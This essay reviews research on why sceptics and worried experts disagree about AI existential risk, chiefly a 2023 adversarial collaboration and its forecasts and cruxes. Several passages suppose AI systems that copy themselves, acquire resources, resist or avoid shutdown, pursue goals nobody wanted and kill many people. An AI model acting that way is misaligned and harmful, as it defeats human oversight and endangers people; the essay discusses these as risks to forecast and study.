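If misunderstanding causes most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who explain their views to each other for long enough should come closer to agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the best test of this so far. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and identify evidence that would change their minds.

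The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or other effective altruists had recommended most of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's view.

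The institute defined an "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, a world economy that stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, or a population that stayed below a million for at least that long. With this definition, people could not disagree about the forecast merely because they had different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe.

The table gives each group's median answers, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report them.

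| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
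| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The estimates had changed only slightly, and the discussion had little to do with the change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

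Rosenberg and colleagues don't think the two groups misunderstood each other much. In a survey at the end, the 22 participants listed the other group's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what that group had written about itself. The sceptics knew about instrumental convergence, for example, and the worried participants knew that killing every human would be difficult. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize.

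### What explained the gap

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

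That figure makes the sceptics seem more stubborn than they were. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1 percent. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates, but they didn't expect to see many.

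Wording still caused minor problems. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, when asked whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried participant may imagine a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that only technically counts as resistance, so the two would draw different conclusions from the same "yes". One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether AI would count as "the main force shaping the future" if people simply took the advice of AI systems that served them well.

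Most of the gap came from expectations about events after 2030. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

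This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, and their hours of discussion may not have included a very persuasive argument. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that better definitions would bring the two sides together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses what well-known optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, also finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morality. But it adds that they understand intelligence and control differently, as Russell and Mitchell did, so some of that disagreement may be about words.

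People also don't seem to be especially obstinate about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34 percent said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said no one's had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

### Newcomers and later evidence

Explanation seems to matter more to people who are new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Those who had heard only a little about the danger raised their estimates of it by an average of 12 percentage points, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

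Soares was also the speaker, and he co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and some may have felt they ought to agree with him. The survey also can't show whether the newcomers had understood the argument or merely found it persuasive. Still, the pattern makes sense if Alice has more to learn from a clear explanation than a superforecaster who has already spent 80 hours on the question. (Field's short texts hardly moved anyone, but his respondents already worked on AI or had published research.)

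Evidence about AI progress hasn't resolved the disagreement either. The sceptics in the 2023 project had taken part in a larger forecasting tournament the year before, and some of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts had given it 8.6 percent. But across all 38 questions that now have answers, the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long term than the others, so the results don't favour either side.

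*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is closer to a substitution test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They note that people mean different things by "strong AGI", and they replace the term with a description of AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

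With that settled, the two teams agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought AI would be a normal technology until such systems existed, and that the world would not be normal at all if companies deployed them within the next decade. Some of the authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and had failed to find any. (Agreement didn't make them right. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious.)

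The two sides still disagree "wildly" about the long term. The AI 2027 team expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think such systems would still have to learn from the real world, which would slow them down. In their guide, they also say that a critic from the AI 2027 team chose the wrong cruxes, because he treated self-improving AI as central and they don't. Two sides that agree on their terms may therefore still disagree about which question to investigate.

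### "AI may go rogue" in other words

Here is a sentence made up of common phrases from public debate:

> Superintelligent AI agents could go rogue and cause a catastrophic accident.

It can be rewritten without "accident", "rogue" or any word for intelligence or agency:

> Companies may build software that is far better than people at almost every kind of work, including planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Training may leave some of it working persistently towards results that nobody at the company wanted. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off, and it could kill a very large number of people.

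The new version is much longer, but a reader can now see several separate claims to accept or reject. Four factual questions remain, and they are close to the ones that divided the two groups in 2023:

1. *How soon, if ever, will software do far better than people at all these kinds of work?* Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected a much longer wait before it ran the world.
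2. *How often will training produce software that keeps working towards a result nobody wanted, even when circumstances change?* Garfinkel's question about whether the process favours harmless designs belongs here, as does the argument about what a model learns from "reward". Researchers can study this in today's systems, though the results may not hold for much more capable ones.
3. *Could the software prevent people from stopping it, and how many could it kill?* Many sceptics thought that a few survivors in remote places would be very hard to reach. That matters a great deal to a forecast of extinction, but much less to one of mass death.
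4. *Would companies and governments notice the problem and deal with it in time?* Krueger expects competition to make developers reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI systems that aren't aligned doesn't seem particularly hard.

The phrase "nobody at the company wanted" is still open to dispute, since an engineer might foresee the result and her manager might not care. But that ambiguity is unlikely to make two people's estimates differ by a factor of 150.

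People who agreed on all four answers might still disagree about what to do, because they would also have to decide how large a risk is acceptable. Some of the sceptics were closer to their opponents on that question than their forecasts suggest. One of them told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25 percent chance.
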